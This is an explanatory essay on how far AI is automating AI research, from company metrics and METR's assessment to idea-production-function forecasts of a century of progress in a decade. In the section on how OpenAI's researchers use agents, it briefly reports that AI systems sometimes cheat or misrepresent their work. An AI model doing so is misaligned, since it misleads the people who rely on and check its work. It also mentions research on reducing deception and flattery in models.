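| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
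| Keep only those runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. An error in METR's assessment would affect nearly the whole table. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible mistakes in the modelling, and could not work out why their earlier model had been so wrong.

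Other forecasters reacted similarly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a "strong update" towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI was better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and colleagues, writing before the assessment came out, were less definite. They expected much more automation over the next few years and thought that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously".

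Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. This record is a reason to take forecasts of the late 2020s seriously, but also to add some time to the earliest ones.

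Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, AI would probably take longer to match all human research effort. The leading AI companies employed roughly 10,000 people in 2025, or 0.1% of the world's ten million researchers. If AI replaced only those 10,000, and its effort then grew 8- to 15-fold a year, it would match all ten million in another 2.6 to 3.3 years, around 2030. A company could run far more than 10,000 copies from the start, which would bring the date forward. But Chan and colleagues expect that AI may automate AI research before most other work, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. Systems that can improve a language model may still lack the judgement and unwritten knowledge that a chemist or a medical researcher needs.

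## How much research does AI do now?

At Anthropic, the best-documented case, AI probably lets each researcher do about two and a half times as much as they could without it. If so, AI research effort at the company is larger than human research effort, by the definition used here. Nobody has measured AI's share of research effort worldwide, but it is almost certainly far smaller. AI companies more often publish other figures, such as the share of code that AI writes, which are easy to misread.

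### What the companies count

The best-known figure is AI's share of merged code, which is code added to a company's own programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this share rose at Anthropic from the low single digits at the start of 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer there was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Other programmers use AI much less. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the American Python functions it examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

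Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader figure. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses running time instead. It adds up the hours that OpenAI researchers' AI agents run and divides by eight to get "agent-workdays". There was less than one agent-workday for each day of human work before June 2026, and there were 3.1 by mid-August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, mistakenly reported this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. As The Rundown AI points out, the figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they do. An agent that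 spends eight hours on a dead end still adds one agent-workday.

OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why a share of the work can mislead

If AI did 26% of a fixed list of tasks and took none of the staff's time, people could get through the list 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. AI research effort would then equal about a third of human effort. But the list isn't fixed, and a comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

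In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

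The 26% also leaves out work that people and AI do together, so it could be too low as well as too high.

A share of code has another problem, which is that it hardly moves once it is high. Suppose people go on writing as much code by hand as before. When AI writes 80% of the total, the total is five times the human part, and at 90% it is ten times. A rise of ten percentage points therefore doubles the amount of code. (If people at Anthropic write no more by hand than in 2024, an eightfold increase implies an AI share of at least 87.5%, which fits "above 80%" but isn't obvious from it.)

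### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

Writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimates how much more research an eightfold increase in code allows. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does nothing for the other half, and that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

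With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by √8, or 2.83-fold.

This is above the limit in the previous section, where AI that does half the job can at most double a researcher's output. That limit assumes code and other work are needed in fixed proportions. Kwa points out that, if so, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much. Extra code must substitute for some of the other work, for instance when a researcher runs many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

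Nobody knows how well it can do so, but the answer turns out to matter little:

| How well code can replace other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If code were a poor replacement for other research tasks, researchers would have moved to those tasks, and only an enormous speed-up could explain so much code. A smaller speed-up would be enough if code were a good replacement, because researchers would have moved towards coding. The two effects almost cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel best for increases of about 7.4-fold.

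The share of time that went to coding matters more. Kwa sets it at half, roughly the median answer from the people he asked. If it were a third, the same formula would give 8^(1/3), or only a doubling.

Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that gives 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5. It could be too low, since it leaves out any help with tasks other than coding.

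Anthropic's staff gave a higher number. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to discount such answers, since Kwa recalls a METR study in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR still considers surveys useful but finds it hard to tell how inflated their results are.

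### Does the pace of progress agree?

If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, AI progress should speed up by less than that, because it also depends on compute for experiments. The table below gives estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. The last column uses each estimate to calculate the speedup in progress from Kwa's figure of 2.5, assuming that each equal multiple of researcher speed multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor.

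| Estimate | Researcher speed-up that doubles progress | Progress at a 2.5-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa uses | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | about 8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | about 40-fold | 1.2-fold |

The last three estimates come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had written that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the 4x productivity gain it observed. The post calls this hard to believe, because people working 40 times as fast should do much more than double the pace of progress.

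METR's assessment of Anthropic, which changed many forecasts in November, offers a check on these numbers because it starts from how fast the models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times its earlier level, as in the first row of the table.

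The agreement is encouraging, but METR's figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also covers only well-defined tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3. The same reasoning and Greenblatt's formula would then imply that researchers are only about 1.5 times as productive.

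Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

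A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done is getting help equivalent to 1.5 extra researchers. At that rate, AI would have passed parity inside Anthropic in the weak sense, meaning that it adds at least as much as doubling the staff would. If all of the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies had the same help, AI would be contributing the equivalent of 15,000 researchers, or only 0.15% of the world's ten million. Most of the research effort AI contributes may well be outside these companies. If AI made the average researcher worldwide just 5% more productive, it would be contributing the equivalent of 500,000 researchers.

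### 440 working years in 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. It is tempting to convert this into human effort:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

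880,000 / 2,000 working hours a year = 440 years

An agent-hour has no fixed value in human hours, so 440 working years of agents can't be treated as 440 researcher-years. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the whole effort would come to about 160 billion tokens. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that would equal about 1,270 years of human work, assuming 250 working days a year. Their margin of error is tenfold either way, which gives a range of 127 to 12,700 years.

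Even a perfect conversion from tokens to human work would measure only how much the agents wrote, including ideas that one copy repeated from another. Nobody knows how many human researchers would have contributed as much. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so the human equivalent could be thousands of years of work, or quite little for people who started with the right idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, some of the credit belongs to human effort.

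These figures are all small compared with the world's research, which totals ten million researcher-years every year. Even 12,700 researcher-years is about 0.13% of that. We can infer little from the solution about AI's share of the world's research, although it is strong evidence of what AI can do.

### Experiments with AI as the researcher

A controlled comparison avoids some of these problems because people and AI work on the same question. In April 2026, Anthropic ran one on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people would need to do with AI more capable than themselves. It measured how much of the gap each group closed between the weak supervisor's score alone and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of AI agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000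 of compute, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The result can't be converted into an equivalent number of human researchers, because two people working for ten weeks might have closed the whole gap or got stuck at 30%.

A larger comparison gave a similar result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents could try a method, check its score and try again.

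AI has improved fastest at this kind of work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, its best model achieved a threefold speed-up on average, and by April 2026 a newer model reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the whole research process. The system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Chan and colleagues report that one paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept weaker and more preliminary work than the conferences that host them, so this is evidence that AI can produce a passable paper, but it doesn't show that the paper was worth writing.

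### Can AI judge research?

Choosing what to work on is harder to test, because there is often no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often a model agrees with experts about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

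Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). These models are among the systems that do so well at carrying out research, so that ability and the ability to judge proposals don't seem to improve together. The test measures agreement with experts, though, and not whether a proposal would have worked. A model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them, although it would be odd for that to produce results so close to guessing.

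Anthropic has evidence more favourable to AI on smaller decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

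As Anthropic says, this isn't a fair contest between AI and people, because it deliberately chose moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean AI has caught up with human judgement. The 13-point rise in the score is better evidence, though with 129 cases it is only about twice its standard error.

The way OpenAI's researchers use their agents is consistent with the weaker results. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write, while code, technical help and the monitoring of experiments make up much more. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. AI still can't do some tasks, such as the debugging problems that GPT-6 fails to solve. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent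 their work. People have to spend time checking for this, which reduces what AI contributes.

### Measuring research effort directly

The definition of AI research effort suggests an experiment in which a company lets researchers use AI on a random half of their tasks and compares the results. METR has done this with programmers, but Kwa reports that people now like working with AI so much that METR could not run such a trial again. This makes the experiment harder to run at a time when its result matters more. The experiment would also miss projects that nobody would attempt without AI.

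*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could report regularly. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. A sensible company keeps buying AI labour until another dollar spent on it adds no more than another dollar spent on salaries, so its spending is some evidence of how much AI contributes.

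OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share of research costs. Its median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $3,000 a day, AI makes up 17% of the combined cost for the median researcher and 70% for the heaviest users. But this share would be misleading if the price of AI fell quickly, since AI could then do more while costing less. Total spending on chips is an even worse measure, because it also rises when experiments get bigger. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately what they spend on people, on compute for experiments and on compute for AI that does researchers' work.

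A second proposed measure is how researchers spend their time. This would help settle the uncertainty in Kwa's calculation, where coding could take from 17% to 83% of a researcher's day. It would also show which tasks people still can't hand over to AI.

Companies have begun to publish some of this. In November, OpenAI released a follow-up covering the cost of agents relative to staff and where researchers spend their time. Disclosure is still mostly voluntary. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what they have to measure.

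## How much faster would technology advance with more research effort?

Technological progress speeds up by much less than research effort grows. How much less depends on the equation relating the two, which economists have only been able to fit to slow growth. Under the equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort must slightly more than double every year to produce a century of progress in a decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, well above that rate. But under another equation, which past data can't rule out, the same effort would produce about 70 years of progress in the decade, or fewer than 40 if ideas also keep getting harder to find.

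### The idea production function

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Economists call it an idea production function:

(dA/dt) / A = α S^λ A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, so the left side is the pace of progress, in per cent a year. Economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. *S* is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

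The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns. λ (lambda) covers what economists call "stepping on toes", where researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress only 32 times as fast (100^0.75). β (beta) covers "fishing out", where people find the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the level of technology makes progress 5.3 times slower for the same effort (2^2.4).

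In ordinary times the two effects balance. If research effort grows 4% a year, S^λ grows 0.75 × 4% = 3% a year. The pace of progress stays constant if A^(−β) shrinks by 3% a year, which happens when technology grows by

3% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

At the paper's figure for the normal pace of progress, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a hundred years, so a century of progress in a decade means a 3.5-fold improvement in ten years.

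The equation implies that progress depends on a growing supply of researchers. If research effort stopped growing today, the pace would halve in about 33 years.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

The main evidence for fishing out comes from Bloom and colleagues, who define research productivity as the pace of progress divided by the number of effective researchers. The 23-fold rise in US research effort over seven decades brought no lasting rise in economic growth, so each researcher contributed far less to it. They found the same pattern in individual industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

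*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges this interpretation. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, which works only if ideas always turn into growth at the same rate. Fort and colleagues instead measure ideas separately from growth, using US patents linked to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. They find that patents per dollar of research spending rose. When a firm spent 10% more on research, it later received about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more towards the end. Firms with more new patents also grew faster, and this link didn't weaken. But the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents fell.

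Patents are a questionable measure of ideas, because companies patent only some of their ideas and patent law changes. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened. This is a good response to the concern about patent quality, but it doesn't address ideas that nobody patents, which might be the ones getting harder to find.

In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell mentions another explanation, from James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that companies increasingly do research to take business from each other. Amazon's investment in logistics might make it billions, but if shoppers would otherwise have paid a penny more at Walmart, the investment adds very little to output. In the national statistics, this looks just like ideas getting harder to find.

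These objections matter for the forecast, but mostly in its favour. If some of the slowdown has other causes, β is lower than 2.4 and extra research effort would advance technology further. With β at 1.2, and progress still starting at 1.25% a year, the conservative scenario would produce about 510 years of progress in a decade instead of about 280. (Whether people would become richer at the same rate is another matter, since whatever has been holding back growth might continue to do so.)

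A deeper problem is that β might not be constant. Fort and colleagues complain that economists can match any data by choosing a new β for each period and industry. Trammell points out that estimates for the distant past, when populations were small and technology changed very slowly, show hardly any fishing out. He once took this as a sign that ideas were getting harder to find at an increasing rate, but now thinks the distant past isn't comparable to more recent times.

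### Why 600-fold is not enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the effort required for a century in a decade in two steps. First, research effort jumps by enough to make progress ten times as fast immediately. Since the pace rises with S^0.75, this takes a jump of

10^(1/0.75) = 21.5

Second, effort has to keep growing, or fishing out would slow progress down again. Normal progress takes 4% growth a year, so they assume that progress ten times as fast takes 40%. Over ten years:

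21.5 × 1.4^10 = 21.5 × 28.9 ≈ 620

This is the source of their 600-fold requirement, but the second step contains a small error. It uses growth of 40% a year for ten years, which multiplies research effort by 29, while growth of 4% a year for a hundred years multiplies it by about 50.5 (1.04^100). Making a century of discoveries in ten years requires the larger increase, because researchers still have to overcome a full century of discoveries getting harder to find. The requirement is then 21.5 × 50.5, or about 1,090-fold.

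If research effort grows at a steady rate rather than jumping 21-fold overnight, most of the increase comes late in the decade, so the total rise has to be larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in the same footnote that the growth required is about 100% a year. That is 1,024-fold over ten years, though their main text keeps the figure of 600-fold.

We can solve the equation exactly. Set technology and research effort to 1 at the start, so that α is the starting pace, 0.0125. Multiplying both sides by A^2.4 and adding up over the decade gives

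A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × E

where *E* is the sum of S^0.75 over the ten years and 0.03 is 2.4 × 0.0125. If effort multiplies by *m* each year,

E = (m^7.5 − 1) / (0.75 × ln m)

To express the result in years of normal progress, divide ln A by 0.0125:

years of progress = ln(1 + 0.03 × E) / 0.03

For this to equal 100, *E* has to be about 636, which makes *m* 2.2. Research effort therefore has to multiply by 2.2 each year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade. But when AI research effort equals human effort, total effort is already twice the human level. If all of it grew at the same rate from there, it would have to multiply by 2.0 each year, or about 1,200-fold over the decade. Only the AI half would grow quickly, so the true requirement is closer to 2.2.

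A smooth 620-fold rise in research effort would produce 72 years of progress in a decade if it started from the human level, or 88 years if it started from twice that level. That would still be an extraordinary change, but it is less than the paper's estimate.

### The conservative scenario, recalculated

In the conservative scenario, with effort growing fivefold a year from the human level, the formula gives:

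E = (5^7.5 − 1) / (0.75 × ln 5) = 174,692 / 1.207 ≈ 144,700

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × 144,700 ≈ 4,340

A = 4,340^(1/2.4) ≈ 33

years of progress = ln(4,340) / 0.03 ≈ 280

If research effort starts at twice the human level, technology improves 41-fold, equal to about 300 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse report about 50-fold and more than 300 years. They don't show the steps, but they may have calculated one year at a time using the effort reached at the end of each year, which gives 49-fold. The difference hardly matters here. Research would produce a hundred years of progress in five and a half years, and by the end of the decade each calendar year would bring about 40 years of normal progress.

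The margin is much smaller if research effort grows more slowly. The table below applies the same formula to slower growth, including the corrections for how efficiency gains reduce running costs.

| What grows in the decade after parity | Growth in effort over the decade | Years of progress, starting at the human level | Years of progress, starting at twice that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the performance of chips, with flat spending | 54-fold | 35 | 48 |
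| Only inference compute, at 2-fold a year | 1,000-fold | 81 | 97 |
| Chip performance and algorithms, with flat spending | 5,400-fold | 114 | 131 |
| The conservative scenario under the square-root rule | 100,000-fold | 176 | 193 |
| The conservative scenario as published | 10 million-fold | 279 | 297 |

If algorithms stop improving and only inference compute grows, the result is 81 to 97 years, close to but below a century. Any substantial improvement in algorithms raises it above a century, unless spending on chips collapses.

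The table also gives reason to doubt the paper's 10,000-fold requirement, which includes an allowance for slow experiments. With steady growth from the human level, a 10,000-fold rise produces only 126 years of progress, so the allowance covers losing about a fifth of that progress. That isn't much if physical work seriously limits progress.

### History reveals only a ratio

The value of λ is less certain than a figure like 0.75 suggests. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio of their growth rates, which depends on λ divided by β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls λ/β central to the long-run behavior of such models. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if there is no duplication (λ = 1) and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Both pairs give a ratio of a little over 0.3 and fit the past almost equally well.

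They don't give the same forecast, because a sudden surge in research effort would cause much more duplication if λ is low. The next table keeps the ratio and the starting pace fixed and changes only λ:

| λ | β | Yearly growth needed for a century in a decade | Total growth needed | Years of progress when effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8-fold | 27,000-fold | 218 |
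| 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.2-fold | 2,700-fold | 279 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0-fold | 920-fold | 310 |

The total growth required varies by a factor of about 30. The conservative scenario meets the requirement in every row, but growth in inference compute alone would fall well short if λ were 0.5.

There are arguments for both higher and lower values of λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite economists who put it above 0.5, and a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication is really a decline in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number grows, which suggests a λ closer to 1, but copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways, which suggests a lower value. Erdil and colleagues mention a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs,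 while another found only weak fishing out.

Better statistics may not settle the value of λ. Erdil and colleagues tried to fit the equation to US productivity, computer chess and other software, and often couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would implausibly mean that research effort made no difference. The problem is partly that research effort is hard to measure. For chess programs, one could count only the few people who write the best ones, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The first group may grow much faster than the second, which would lead to a different estimate of λ. Researchers also benefit from discoveries in other fields and from faster computers, neither of which is included in a count of researchers.

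Total factor productivity has problems too, because economists can't observe it. They calculate how much growth should have come from more workers, better education and more equipment, and attribute the rest to technology. If they change how much growth they credit to education, the measured level of technology changes as well.

### What if the returns fade faster?

Everything above assumes that λ stays the same however large research effort becomes. Going from ten researchers to twenty then speeds up progress by exactly the same proportion as going from ten billion to twenty billion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an alternative in a footnote, which it credits to Trammell:

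g = θ ln S

Here *g* is the pace of progress, *S* is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. The pace depends on the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the pace instead of multiplying it. The footnote ignores fishing out and sets the units so that, at today's level of effort, 1% more effort still makes progress 0.75% faster. This requires ln *S* to start at 1/0.75 = 1.33.

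A ten-million-fold rise in effort adds 16.1 to ln S, so the pace rises by a factor of

(1.33 + 16.1) / 1.33 ≈ 13

MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that this is somewhat above the tenfold speed-up they need, though close enough that "the case no longer seems clear". The result is worse for their argument than that, because progress reaches 13 times its normal pace only at the end of the decade. As effort grows fivefold a year, ln S rises in a straight line and averages 9.4. The average pace is 9.4 / 1.33, or about 7 times normal, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress. For it to bring a century of progress, effort would have to grow about 11-fold a year.

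That is before ideas get any harder to find. If we add fishing out, with β at 2.4 as before, the 70 years goes into the same formula as *E*:

ln(1 + 0.03 × 70) / 0.03 ≈ 38 years

Even if AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, a decade would then bring only 53 years of progress. On this version of the equation, no plausible growth in that effort would produce a century of progress in a decade, although technology would still advance about four times as fast as normal.

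### Why the past cannot decide between them

The two forms give almost the same answer for the changes in research effort that economists can observe:

| Research effort multiplies by | Pace of progress, power form (S^0.75) | Pace of progress, logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (one normal year) | 1.030 | 1.029 |
| 1.48 (ten normal years) | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 6.2 |
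| 10 million | 178,000 | 13 |

(Both columns leave out fishing out, which is why the figures in the middle column look so extreme.)

After ten years of normal growth, the forms differ by about 4%. Productivity growth varies by much more than that from one decade to the next, and a slightly different β would remove the difference anyway. A longer history, with a much larger rise in effort, shows that the logarithmic form can't be true at every level of effort. In that form, progress stops at about a quarter of today's effort, where ln S is zero. If effort has grown 4% a year, it was last that low in the early 1990s, and technology was certainly advancing before then.

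But this doesn't show that the power form holds at higher levels of effort. Progress could follow S^0.75 up to today's level and the logarithm above it. That equation would fit every past observation as well as the power form does, because the world has never had more researchers than it has now. The two equations would give different predictions only if AI pushed research effort above today's level, which is the case we need to predict. Ord makes a related point about models of self-improving AI, where the choice of equation can largely determine the result.

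So the choice has to rest on reasons other than fit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a good reason to doubt the power form. The example is a factory that makes robots, whose owners want to make them more cheaply. No number of engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Yet the power form implies that enough engineers could do it.

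A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second research team adds nothing new if it writes the same blueprint as the first. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different parts and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The parallelization technology available at any given time limits how many researchers can usefully work on a problem.

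The limit on how many researchers can usefully work together isn't fixed, however, which is the main weakness of using the logarithmic form to forecast a whole decade. Writing, universities and the internet all made it easier to divide up research, and Trammell thinks such improvements have usually kept up with the number of researchers. AI researchers might be much easier to organise than people, because each new copy can start with everything the others know. He expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the limit.

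The similarity between copies of a model can also slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may learn to make the copies more varied.

Trammell told Epoch AI that the standard equation could err in either direction. Part of what λ measures is the large amount of time people lose explaining things to each other. If developers used extra computing power to build one larger mind instead of four separate ones, much of that loss might disappear, and λ would be too low. He still considers the equation useful for simple questions that don't go too far beyond the data, but a ten-million-fold rise in research effort goes very far beyond it.

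The logarithmic form is probably too pessimistic for ten years of rapid technological change, because it assumes that better tools never raise the number of researchers who can work at once. The power form is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that better tools always raise that number enough. The same growth in research effort would therefore probably produce between about 40 and 300 years of progress, and a century is well within that range.

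AI makes it possible to narrow this range by experiment, which was never practical with human researchers. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time. If each doubling of the group raised progress by the same proportion, that would support the power form. If the proportion shrank with each doubling, researchers could see at what size the agents began to repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination raised that size. The experiment would need to separate duplication from fishing out, since a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner. As Trammell says, hardly anyone has studied the question.

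## Could experiments, equipment and waiting time hold progress back?

Physical limits could cut the forecast by far more than MacAskill and Moorhouse allow. The idea production function, as used so far, counts only thinking as research effort, but research also needs laboratories, materials, people to do physical work and time for results to arrive. If extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of these, the conservative scenario still produces a century of progress in a decade. Otherwise, even unlimited thinking would produce less than twenty years of progress in that time.

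Moorhouse acknowledged the problem in his reply to a critic. If AI makes the tasks that fill 20% of a researcher's time 1,000 times faster, the whole job gets done at most 25% faster, because the other 80% takes as long as before. If a biologist spends much of the week growing cells and running instruments, a similar limit applies even to AI that can do all of the biologist's thinking.

Waiting is a separate problem from a lack of equipment because spending more money doesn't shorten it. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over two years takes at least two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that fixed lags of a few years would delay a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. That is true if the wait happens once, as when a finished invention needs approval, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Five successive two-year trials take ten years,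 however many researchers plan them.

### Two models of thinking and equipment

In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* splits research effort into thinking (*C*) and physical labour and equipment (*P*), and combines them in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The weight of 0.7 comes from US data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending. The pace of progress still rises with research effort to the power of 0.75, so if *P* stays fixed, the pace rises with C^(0.7 × 0.75), or C^0.525.

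Thinking now has to jump 80-fold (10^(1/0.525)) instead of 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast overnight. It then has to grow by 57% a year instead of 40% to stay at that pace, because only 70% of its growth counts. The paper's method gives a total of 80.3 × 1.571^10, or about 7,400-fold, so the requirement of 10,000-fold is a fair rounding.

Steady growth takes more, for the reason given in the previous section: most of the increase comes late in the decade. With 0.525 in place of 0.75, the condition for a century in a decade becomes

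(m^5.25 − 1) / (0.525 × ln m) = 636

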